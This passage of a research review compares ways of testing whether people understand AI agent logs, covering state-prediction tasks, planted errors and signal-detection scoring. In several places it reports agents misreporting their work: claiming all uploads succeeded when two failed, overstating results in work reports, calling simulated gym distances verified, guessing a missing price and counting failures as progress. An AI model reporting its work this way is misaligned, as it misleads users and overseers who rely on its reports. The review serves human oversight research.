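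The study used a language model for two of its measurements, and the researchers checked both by hand. The model extracted steps from agents' plans accurately enough to pass, with an F1 of 0.814 against a threshold of 0.75. It failed the check on the other measurement, which was judging whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't settle. On 99 claims, the model and the human coder agreed only 56% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The model accepted 67% of the claims, and the human coder accepted 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from their estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. The failed step also supplied some of the matches behind the omission figure of 0.906. Because it accepted too many claims, the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

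No human readers took part, so neither figure measures what people understand. A developer who knows the project might infer a lot from a four-line report, for example that the agent must have read a file before editing it, while another might skim the report and remember nothing.

### Experiments on program traces

Software engineers had a similar problem long before AI agents. An execution trace records the calls between parts of a program as it runs, and can contain many thousands of them. *Trace Visualization for Program Comprehension* (Cornelissen, Zaidman and colleagues, 2009) reports a controlled experiment with 24 people that tested whether drawing the trace helped people understand the program. *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization* (Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen, 2011) extended the experiment to 34 people, mostly doctoral and master's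 students.

All the participants answered questions about Checkstyle, a program that checks whether code follows a set of style rules. Half used only Eclipse, an ordinary programming environment, while the other half also had EXTRAVIS, which draws a trace as a compressed timeline and as a circle of program parts joined by lines. On the six tasks the researchers analysed, the EXTRAVIS group scored an average of 17.9 points out of 24, 43% more than the Eclipse group's 12.5, and took 60 minutes, 22% less than the Eclipse group's 77.

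The researchers asked open questions, which are harder to answer by guessing, and scored each answer from 0 to 4. Open answers take more judgement to grade, so they wrote model answers and had Checkstyle's lead developer review them. Two of the researchers then graded the same five participants separately, and their totals never differed by more than one point. To avoid choosing tasks that suited their own tool, the researchers covered nine comprehension activities that others had collected from earlier studies.

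The benefit varied a lot between questions. EXTRAVIS users took half as long as the Eclipse group to find classes that many other classes call, and scored 1.1 points higher. The groups did about equally well at describing the program's main stages. On a question about how Checkstyle reports violations, the Eclipse group was faster and more accurate, perhaps because the question gave no obvious place to start in the trace. Cornelissen and colleagues left this task and the next one out of the totals because some people had run out of time. A study of agent logs could easily also find that a format helps on one kind of question and hurts on another.

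Because the Eclipse group had no traces, the experiment shows that a trace with a good display is more useful than the code alone, but it doesn't compare two ways of showing the same trace. Fittkau, Finke and colleagues (2015) came closer in *Comparing Trace Visualizations for Program Comprehension through Controlled Experiments*. They gave two groups the same traces, one using EXTRAVIS and the other using their own tool, ExplorViz. EXTRAVIS first shows the contents of every package (a folder of related code), while ExplorViz keeps packages closed until the user opens them. On a trace of 421,239 calls, the ExplorViz group scored 61% higher and took 28% less time. In a second experiment, on a trace of only 388 calls, the ExplorViz group scored 39% higher, but the difference in time was not significant.

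This is encouraging for grouping, especially for long logs, but the closed packages may not be the reason. Some EXTRAVIS users confused the colours for incoming and outgoing calls, and others missed calls that appeared as very thin lines. Packages also group code by its place in the program rather than by purpose, so they can't mislead users the way a label like "Move to Accounts" can.

Fittkau and colleagues also shuffled the answers before grading, so that neither of the two graders knew which tool a participant had used. With agent logs, it would be harder to hide which version a participant had read, because graders may recognize wording from the group labels. A participant who writes "then it sent to accountant", for example, has probably seen the label. Having someone paraphrase the answers before grading would help.

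### Scored comprehension of agent logs

Two studies from 2026 used scored questions to compare displays of agent logs. Zhao and colleagues tested AgentGUI against the standard viewer for Hermes, an open-source agent. Eight people each read two runs, one in each interface. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI, taking an average of 90 seconds per question, and 80% with the standard viewer, taking 145 seconds. Without one score of 50%, the average for the standard viewer would have been about 84%.

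The test usefully gave users of both interfaces access to the same categories of information, so AgentGUI's users did not simply have more to read. But the quiz told participants where to find the relevant information, so it measured how quickly they could look up a fact and may not show much about what they would learn from reading the log unprompted. AgentGUI also mostly separates actions by type, such as reasoning, tool requests and tool results, and doesn't group them into steps with a purpose.

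In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, an interface that groups a coding agent's actions into cards, one for each subtask or helper agent, and draws the actions on each card as a graph. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about an excerpt from a different real session. They saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five in the agent's ordinary terminal output. They got 95% right with VibeTrace, averaging 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% right with the terminal, averaging 99.7 seconds.

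These differences are large, and easy questions can't explain them because both groups of participants saw every question in one format or the other. But VibeTrace also marks failed actions in red, which may explain most of the difference on questions that asked participants to locate an error. The test also asked only one question per excerpt, so it couldn't show whether anyone had followed a whole run.

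Peng and Li's test of AgentTrace also scored comprehension, as part of a study of harmful actions. None of the three studies compared a raw log with the same log grouped under purpose labels while keeping everything else the same.

### Asking for an explanation instead

A fixed question can tell people what the agent did. For example, someone who reads "Why did the agent click 'Replace'?" learns that it clicked "Replace". Researchers can avoid this by asking people to describe the run in their own words before asking anything specific. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* scored the depth of spoken explanations by counting the segments that the researchers coded. This gives higher scores to people who notice more, but it could also favor people who talk more. A safer method is to list the important facts in the log beforehand, then count how many of them each person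 mentions and how many false statements they make.

In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked developers to explain what had gone wrong. Their system summarizes the work of a team of agents in three layers. The top layer lists the plans, with the status of each action in them. The middle layer describes the operations within an action, and the bottom layer contains the log entries. For the baseline, the researchers kept the same tool but replaced the layers with a chronological log, so the comparison is closer than it would be with an unrelated log viewer.

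Twelve developers each examined two runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs several others. They had 20 minutes per run and used a different interface for each. The researchers had tried the system on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and selected four runs that ended in a wrong answer. They asked participants to identify the error, so everyone knew there was one.

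Participants reported an average of 3.67 failures per run with DiLLS and 2.25 with the chronological log. The advantage was clearest for bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see without an overview of the run. Participants were also more confident in their findings with DiLLS, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.42 for the log.

It is less clear how many of the reported failures were real. Sheng and colleagues had no answer key and acknowledged that it would be hard to make one, so they asked participants to support each failure with evidence from the log. They also measured agreement among the three people who examined each run in each format. All three reported the same failure in 58% of cases with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the log. The higher agreement may not mean greater accuracy, because DiLLS showed all three people the same "failed" tags and warning icons, which could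 have led them to the same conclusion whether or not it was right.

Some of that information came from the agents' assessments of their own progress, which the system had prompted them to give. One participant, who was checking the details because she was looking for a failure, noticed that the agents had counted an unsuccessful attempt as progress. The attempt had only found the same web address as before and had again failed to get the information they needed.

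## Asking users to predict the resulting state

A state-prediction task tests whether people know what state an agent left things in, not only what it did. Participants read a log and describe what the affected folders, accounts and settings now look like. Researchers then compare the answers with a record of the actual state.

### How the task works

Researchers save one snapshot of the state before the agent starts and another when it stops, and the differences form the answer key. The snapshots should come from the file system or database, not the screen. *EnvOS* (2026), which describes a way to audit computer-use agents, notes that a screenshot can show a new value that the database never stored. Researchers should also decide in advance which differences count. For example, opening a file may change its "last opened" date, and participants shouldn't lose marks for leaving that out.

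Participants first learn the starting state. In the invoice example, Downloads contains six invoices, Accounts contains ten files, and only the user can open Accounts. Participants then read the log in one of the formats. Hiding the log before asking about the end state tests what people understood and remembered, while leaving it visible tests what they can work out from it. A visible log is closer to ordinary review, since users can usually scroll back, but a question like "Who can edit the folder?" then prompts people to look for a sharing action they might otherwise have missed. One solution is to hide the log, ask people to list everything that has changed, and then show the log again for questions about specific items.

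The instructions should ask users what the agent accomplished, not what it attempted. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people who compared videos of agents had to note what each agent completed and ignore anything that failed or didn't finish. Log readers need similar instructions, because a click that worked and a click that did nothing can look the same in a log.

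The table shows what each format of the invoice log allows a reader to work out.

| Question | Correct answer | Step labels only | Raw log or opened steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the six invoices? | In Accounts | Enough | Enough |
| How many files does Accounts hold? | 15 | Not enough; "Move to Accounts" suggests 16 | Enough: 10 + 6 − 1 |
| Who can edit Accounts? | Anyone with the link | Not enough; "Send to accountant" suggests only the accountant | Enough, from action 9 |
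| What did the accountant receive? | An email with a link | Not enough; the label suggests the files themselves | Enough, from actions 10 to 12 |
| Can the user recover the replaced file? | Depends on whether a backup exists | Not enough | Not enough |

The file count is not in the log, so asking users for it is a harder test than asking what the agent clicked. Some displays remove this difficulty, such as VibeTrace, the interface that Yan and colleagues tested, which stores the resulting state with each action and shows it when the user hovers over the action. A fair comparison would include the resulting state in both the grouped and raw logs.

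### Scoring the predictions

When participants list the changes in their own words, researchers can calculate precision and recall:

precision = |P ∩ C| / |P|  recall = |P ∩ C| / |C|

P is the set of changes a participant predicted, C is the set of changes that happened, and P ∩ C is the set of correct predictions. The invoice agent moved the invoices, emailed the accountant, destroyed an older file and opened the folder to anyone with the link. A participant who read only the labels might predict that the invoices moved, that the accountant got an email, and that only the accountant gained access to the folder. Two of these three predictions are correct, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67. They cover two of the four changes that happened, so recall is 2/4, or 0.5.

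These scores depend on how researchers count changes. If each moved invoice counts as a separate change, the same person has a precision of 7/8 and a recall of 7/9 without knowing any more. If an agent moved 300 files and deleted one, nearly everyone would get an excellent score under this method, even if they missed the deletion.

Separate scores for intended changes and side effects largely solve this. The label reader found both intended changes but neither side effect, however many invoices there were. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division to score agents. Each task lists the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message.

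Researchers can also give participants a set of statements about the end state and ask how likely each is to be true. The Brier score is the average squared error of these probabilities:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of statements, pᵢ is the probability the participant gives to statement i, and oᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose the label reader is 95% sure that the invoices are in Accounts and 95% sure that the accountant has an email, but gives only a 5% chance that an older file was lost and a 10% chance that anyone with the link can edit. All four statements are true. The score is (0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.9025 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

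Participants can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If someone believes that a statement has probability q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q.

### Guessing from the purpose

Most agents do most of what the user asked, so people can predict much of the end state from the request alone, just as they can answer purpose questions from it. Someone who knows only that the user wanted six invoices moved and the accountant told would predict the same two changes as someone who read the labels, and would also expect 16 files. If researchers tested only intended changes, they would attribute to the labels knowledge that people already had from the request.

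A no-log control group reveals how much people can guess. These participants see the request and the starting state, and then predict the end state without a log. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have a formula for this kind of comparison, which they used to measure how much a language model's explanations help others predict its answers. Adapted to logs, it is

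gain = (A_log − A_none) / (1 − A_none)

A_log is accuracy with the log and A_none is accuracy without it. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the log delivered. Suppose people get 60% right with no log, 64% with step labels and 80% with the raw log. The gain is then 0.10 for the labels and 0.50 for the raw log, which shows the difference more clearly than the accuracy scores do. A negative gain would mean that the log made people's predictions less accurate. The measure becomes unstable when people are already nearly perfect without a log, because the denominator is then tiny.

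In Mayne and colleagues' tests, explanations from 18 models achieved gains of 11% to 37%, but the predictors were five other language models, not people. To check whether any sensible explanation would have worked as well, they substituted explanations from different models that had given the same answer, and these helped less. A log study could similarly show one group of participants a plausible list of steps that a model wrote from the request alone. If that group predicts the end state as well as people who see the real labels, the labels contain little information about what happened in that run.

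The other safeguard is to include runs that didn't end as the user would expect. These could be produced with the method of Yin and colleagues, who ran 519 browser tasks twice with the same instruction, once on a normal website and once with an added complication, such as a server error or a false success message. The complications lowered the pass rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. When one run in a pair succeeds and the other fails, a participant who predicts from the purpose alone will give the same answer for both and can be right about only one.

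If half the runs in an experiment go wrong, participants will soon become more suspicious than they would be at home, and the results will come from unusually careful readers.

### Earlier prediction tests

Testing understanding through prediction comes from three older lines of research. In explainable AI, people taking a forward simulation test predict a model's output for a given input, usually with explanations to help them. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see one input and its output, then predict what the model would do if the input changed.

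In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants predicted the outputs, studied explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. Correct and incorrect model outputs were equally common, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the true answer instead of the model's. In the forward test, the explained examples were different from the test items, because in some earlier studies the explanation had revealed the answer. A log can also reveal the answer, for example if its last line is "15 files in Accounts".

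Before seeing explanations, participants scored 62.7% on the reviews and 70.7% on the income data. LIME, a method that shows how much each feature contributed to an output, added 11.3 points on the income data. Another method, which compares an input with a similar known case, added 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. No other improvement was statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons in the two results tables, one might expect about one significant result by chance. No group took the test twice without explanations, so some of the gains could have come from practice. A log study can avoid this problem by using a separate group that sees no logs, instead of testing the same people before and after they read the logs.

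Later results with language models are no more encouraging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer variations on yes/no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they could read the model's explanations, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

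A second line of research concerns agents that learn through trial and error (reinforcement learning). Such an agent may face far too many situations for anyone to review, so researchers summarize its behaviour with a few examples. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir that picks moments when the choice of action matters most. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues showed 147 people summaries made of examples and asked each person to predict nine actions in new situations. They compared summaries designed for readers who look for similar past cases with summaries designed for readers who infer the agent's goal. In a simulation of medical treatment, people predicted 45% of actions correctly with the first type and 33% with the second, compared with 25% by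 chance. In a game on a grid of coloured tiles, the results were 38% and 37%, compared with 20% by chance.

How people used the summary mattered more in the game. The 20 people who described working out the agent's goal predicted 66% of its moves correctly, and the 11 who looked for similar cases predicted 27%, although both groups were small. More recently, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how several agents coordinate. Its 20 participants answered questions better with these summaries than with a display of each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. The researchers suspected that this display was misleading, because the most likely sequences for separate agents may not fit together.

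The third line of research began in aviation. Situation awareness means noticing what is around you, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Mica Endsley's test of it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), dates from 1988. According to UC San Diego's *Situational Awareness*, it originally used flight simulations. The experimenter freezes the task and blanks the screen, then asks the operator about the situation. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), for example, 66 people worked with robot vehicles in a simulator that paused five times per session. At each pause, they answered questions about what they perceived, what it meant, and what would happen next.

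Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies gives modest support for hiding the log while users answer questions. It compared SAGAT, which hides the display during questions, with a technique that leaves it visible. SAGAT was more likely to detect differences between conditions (94% compared with 64%) and did not rely too heavily on memory, but the two techniques predicted performance equally well. The support is only modest because Endsley developed SAGAT and because a pilot's display, unlike a finished log, changes constantly.

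### Predicting the next action is a different skill

In most of the simulation and summary tests, people predict what a system will do next or what it would do in a new situation, which requires knowing the agent's habits or goals. But to infer the state an agent left, they need to know what its actions did, and that depends on the software. Someone might correctly predict that an agent will click "Replace" whenever two files have the same name without realizing that this destroys one of them.

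In a grouped log, a label like "Send to accountant" helps users predict the agent's next action, since an agent with that goal will probably write an email soon, but it doesn't help much in working out who can now edit the folder. Players in the grid game who worked out the agent's goal predicted its moves well, but this doesn't suggest that purpose labels would help people infer a resulting state. SAGAT is closer to state prediction because many of its questions are about the situation at the moment of the freeze.

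### The missing comparison

No study appears to compare how well people predict the resulting state from grouped and raw logs of the same agent runs. One of the few that come close is by Peng and Li, who asked participants factual questions, including whether the agent had left lasting changes. Participants answered 84.7% of the questions correctly with AgentTrace and 61.3% with the baseline. But AgentTrace has a panel that lists lasting changes, so participants could read that answer without inferring it. The same applies to the study's recovery-planning score, for which participants named what they would undo.

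Zhao and colleagues asked about the files an agent had produced, which are part of the end state. Participants answered these questions an average of 74 seconds faster with AgentGUI, but both interfaces let them look up the files. *AgentStepper* (2026) compared its interface with actual raw logs, which participants read in an ordinary code editor. Its 14 questions were about a coding agent's behaviour, and its interface also differed from the raw logs in more than grouping.

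It is therefore plausible, but untested, that users reading grouped logs would predict side effects less accurately than users reading raw logs, and intended changes about as accurately. Testing this would take fairly little work, since the snapshots provide most of the correct answers.

### When the log is wrong

Logs sometimes misstate the outcome, so even a careful reader may get the state wrong. How researchers should treat such cases depends on where the mistake arose.

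Often the raw log is accurate but the agent's account of it is false. *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of an upload tool that reports three successes and two failures, after which the agent tells the user that all five files were uploaded. A user with the raw log can find the two failures, but one who sees only the label "Upload files" will probably predict that all five files are there. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it studied overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported that it was done. The actions had worked, but the pull request was unchanged because the agent had pushed to a different branch. A user could find this error in the log only if they knew which branch the pull request used.

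In other cases the software gives the agent false information, and the raw log faithfully records it. Yin and colleagues created this situation deliberately with responses that reported success while leaving the website's data unchanged. Agents failed 70% of these runs. The shopping-cart log that listed three items when the cart held two is a similar problem for the reader, whatever its cause. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) represents the general problem as

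sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, uₜ₊₁, w)

The next state depends on the current state sₜ, the agent's action uₜ₊₁, and a hidden condition w that determines whether a particular operation takes effect. Neither the agent nor someone reading its log can observe w directly.

If researchers score these runs only against the snapshot, they will mark people wrong for understanding the log correctly. They should prepare a second answer key with the state the log implies, to measure how well people understood the log. The snapshot scores then show whether understanding the log was enough to predict the actual state.

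A raw log can help readers even when the software's response is false. An agent that receives a false success message can reload the page to check whether the change was saved, and the log shows whether it did so. A reader who finds no such check has a reason to put the chance that the change was saved at 80% instead of 99%. In a grouped log, a label like "Save changes" can cover runs with or without the check.

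## Finding errors in the log

In an error-detection test, participants read several logs, only some of which contain a mistake, and decide for each one whether the agent did the job correctly. These tests are more like checking an agent's work at home than comprehension questions are, because a user at home has to notice mistakes without a researcher's prompting.

### Planting an error

Researchers can start with a run in which the agent did everything right and change one thing. For example, they could use a version of the invoice log in which there is no name clash and only the accountant has folder access. The table shows four kinds of error they could plant in it.

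| Kind of error | What the researchers change | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent selects a bank statement in place of one of the invoices | A file name in action 3 |
| Skipped requirement | The agent selects only five of the six invoices | The number of files in action 3 |
| Guessed value | The agent makes up the accountant's email address | No search for the address before action 11 |
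| Unsupported claim of success | The email fails to send, but the agent reports that the accountant has it | An error message after action 12 |

The labels "Collect invoices", "Move to Accounts" and "Send to accountant" could stay the same in all four cases.

Editing a log by hand is risky because one change usually affects later lines. If researchers change a file name in action 3 but miss a later mention of the old name, participants may spot the clumsy edit instead of the error. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids most of this problem by replaying the run. It starts with a script that correctly handles every refund request at a simulated customer-support desk. A program changes the script's actions at one step and runs the edited sequence from the start, so all the responses come from the software. For example, when the edited script looks up an invented product number, the lookup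 actually fails. The software also has to permit the mistake. The simulated refund tool, like a real payment system, pays out even if nobody has checked that the customer is entitled to a refund.

Replaying still leaves some artificial clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the script refunded one amount but the final reply gave the customer a different one, because that reply came from the original run. A real agent that Mohammadi tested stated the amount it had paid in all 20 of its refund replies. These planted errors might therefore be easier to spot in the full log than real ones.

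Keeping the original run gives each faulty log a matched control. If people object to 60% of the faulty versions and 60% of the originals, they haven't detected the errors. Researchers should expect this result when people see only step labels and the error leaves those labels unchanged. Mohammadi showed the same effect with a language model that read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the errors in four categories that didn't affect the reply, but it flagged the matching sound runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of those errors and none of the 100 sound runs.

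### Using errors that agents really made

Researchers can instead select logs in which an agent made mistakes on its own. Planted errors are easier to count and balance, but agents may make a different mix of mistakes. Mohammadi points out that in software testing, planted bugs likewise may not be good substitutes for real ones.

Natural errors can leave more evidence in the log than an error planted by editing a single action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 68 failed runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent assigned to check the results noted that some gym distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A reader of the raw log could find that remark, but a label like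 "Verify gym distances" would hide it.

The errors that users look for in the log should include unsupported claims of success, because agents make many claims about outcomes. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 6,561 of the 20,641 claims in coding agents' self-reports were about outcomes, and most of the others were about actions.

Natural errors are harder to use because researchers have to find them first. If they miss one and label the log correct, they will wrongly record a false alarm when a participant finds it. A reasonable compromise is to model the planted errors on mistakes that agents have made, and to include a few natural errors, scored separately.

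### Judging the run or finding the faulty action

It is worth asking participants both for a verdict on the whole run and for the action that was wrong. A person who rejects the invoice run because the agent filtered the list of files has given the right verdict for a bad reason.

A log can also contain a faulty action and still end well, as when the agent opens the wrong folder and then corrects itself. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) marked errors segment by segment in the logs of agents that research questions online. It found at least one error in 97.3% of failed runs but cautions that errors in the process are not the same as final failure. Researchers should therefore decide in advance whether a corrected mistake makes a log faulty. The same study marked only 2.9% of search-and-retrieval segments as errors, although this was the most common type of segment, so readers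 of such logs have to stay alert through long stretches without errors.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) scored participants' verdicts separately from their answers about which step was faulty. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates, who each checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. Participants who read plain text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time and named the faulty step with 66.1% accuracy. Those who used an interactive graph of the steps scored 85.6% and 85.2%. The graph's advantage was 12 percentage points for verdicts and 19 for naming the step, so verdicts alone would have understated it. This is encouraging for structured displays, although the graph kept the content of every step, while a closed group in an agent log hides it.

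When users have to name the faulty action, researchers need to score both log formats by the same rule. Otherwise, a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of matching the right line in the raw invoice log but a 1 in 3 chance of matching the right label in the grouped one. Researchers can require the exact action in both formats or accept any action within the correct step in both. If users can't open the groups to see individual actions, researchers can only use the more lenient rule.

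### Why some logs must be sound

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A participant who rejected all of them without reading would have been right 90% of the time, better than the average accuracy in any of the four formats. Asking participants to identify the faulty step partly guards against this, but each person saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

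People reported more failures with the layered summaries, but Sheng and colleagues used only failed runs, so it is unclear whether the summaries helped people find real failures or made them more willing to call something a failure. Including runs without failures would have helped distinguish the two.

In the most extreme case, one of Mohammadi's automated judges, a small language model, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 sound runs. It would have ranked first among the five judges if they were scored only on how many errors they caught.

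### Hits, false alarms and readiness to object

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well people can tell faulty logs from sound ones and how readily they object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs from the AI systems they oversee.

The theory assumes that each log leaves the reader with some level of suspicion. Faulty logs arouse more suspicion on average, but there is an overlap, because some sound logs look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reader objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of faulty logs to which people object, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound logs to which they object. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out formulas for this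 kind of task. The two most common measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is how much more suspicion faulty logs arouse than sound ones, on average, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who can't tell the two apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is positive for someone who is reluctant to object and negative for someone who objects readily. Both formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound logs.

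Suppose that people judge 20 faulty and 20 sound logs in each format, with these invented results:

| | Raw log | Grouped log |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| False alarms | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| z(H) | 0.253 | −0.126 |
| z(F) | −0.524 | −1.036 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Criterion, c | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Correct verdicts | 26 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

Readers of the grouped log catch three fewer errors because they object less readily to any log, sound or faulty. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell faulty logs from sound ones, is no lower. Both formats produce the same number of correct verdicts, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the format made no difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes much research on AI-assisted decisions for measuring accuracy and agreement with the AI but not whether a design changes how much evidence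 people require.

With so few logs, none of these differences would be reliable. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the change in d′ would run from about −1 to 1.3, and the interval for the change in c from about −0.1 to 1.0. Detecting a change in c of this size with 80% power would require about 72 judgements of faulty logs and 72 of sound logs in each format.

When scores are calculated for each person, anyone who catches every error has an H of 1, which makes z(H) infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of logs they are divided by. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends this correction for tests of how well people check AI work. A person who finds 8 errors out of 8 then has a hit rate of 8.5/9, or 0.94. The same correction applies to false alarms.

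Researchers can also estimate both measures with a mixed-effects model like the one for correct judgements. It should predict whether a person objected, not whether they were right:

z(p) = −c + d′S − ΔcG + Δd′SG

Here p is the probability of an objection, S is ½ for a faulty log and −½ for a sound one, and G is 0 for a raw log and 1 for a grouped one. Grouping changes the criterion by Δc and sensitivity by Δd′, which are 0.45 and 0.13 in the example. The full model adds terms for differences between people and between logs.

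### When reluctance to object is reasonable

A high threshold for reporting errors is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that one in ten real logs is faulty and that people behave as they did in the invented example. For every 100 raw logs, they would miss 4 errors and raise 27 false alarms. For every 100 grouped logs, they would miss 5.5 errors and raise 13.5 false alarms. The raw log is the better choice only if missing an error is more than nine times as bad as raising a false alarm.

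*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a general rule for the best threshold. If correct decisions have no value beyond avoiding these costs, the user should object when

P(evidence | faulty) / P(evidence | sound) > [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one log in ten is faulty and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right side is 9/20, or 0.45. The user should then object to a log even when the evidence is twice as likely to come from a sound log as from a faulty one.

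If half the logs in an experiment are faulty, the right side falls to 0.05. It is therefore reasonable for participants who know this to be more suspicious, but their values of c don't apply to everyday use. A difference in c between two formats may still apply, as long as participants were equally suspicious when they started reading each.

### The first two Magentic-UI studies

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first ran a formative study to find problems before they designed anything new. Twelve employees of a large technology company each gave Magentic-UI three jobs at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit its plan and take over the browser. The final results were wrong for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists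 and 10 of 12 savings calculations, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when there were two. In six of the wrong savings calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them found the correct answer.

These figures are not detection rates, because the result of each attempt depended on whether the agent made a mistake, whether the participant noticed it, and whether they fixed it together. Some participants also noticed a possible problem and let it go. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway, which suggests a high threshold for intervening rather than a lack of evidence. The study shows that people with a detailed log still let errors through, but it doesn't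 show whether another format would have helped, because everyone used the same display.

The next study came closer to an error-detection test. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed finished runs and said whether the answer was correct. They could also reply that they had insufficient information to confirm it. The researchers prepared three summary designs:

| Design | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers recognized | Average time on wrong answers |
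|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's main actions | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 427 seconds |
| Text with links to supporting screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 294 seconds |
| List of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 542 seconds |

The flowchart is most like a grouped log because it shows the process as a short sequence of steps. People recognized the fewest wrong answers when they used it. The requirements list is organized around what the user asked for. For example, if the task was to find a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the search covered only Fridays.

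We can estimate how well people told right answers from wrong ones (d′) by counting a rejected right answer as a false alarm and correcting for extreme rates. This gives a d′ of about 0.93 for the flowchart, 0.92 for the cited text and 2.14 for the list. The values of c, which are higher when people are more reluctant to object, are 0.73, 0.41 and 0.70. By this calculation, people caught more errors with the cited text than with the flowchart only because they objected more readily, while the list helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The calculation is very rough, because each design had just one run with a right answer.

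Differences in the tasks and the marking are stronger reasons not to read the table as a ranking of formats. Each design had its own tasks. One wrong answer in the flowchart condition was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, while one in the list condition was a list of gyms that included three too many. The gyms may have been easier to check. During the study, the researchers realized that "insufficient information" was a valid reply for some tasks, and they decided which ones before the analysis. A participant who always gave that reply would have been marked correct on both wrong answers with the cited text, but on only one of the two with each of the other designs.

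The researchers also made the summaries by hand, and automatically generated ones might work less well. The full Magentic-UI log was always available, and participants consulted it eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text. The list's advantage could therefore come partly from the log, or from the extra time people spent.

No condition gave participants only the full log, and even that log contained summaries of groups of actions. The researchers asked eight participants about validation, and on average they ranked the full log as the most helpful of the four displays for that purpose, although it came last in overall preference. The study can't show whether the full log actually helped most with validation. A third study compared a new interface with the ordinary Magentic-UI log, but the two didn't differ in grouping. No one seems to have done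 the more direct experiment yet, in which people look for errors in the same faulty and sound runs shown both raw and grouped.

### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

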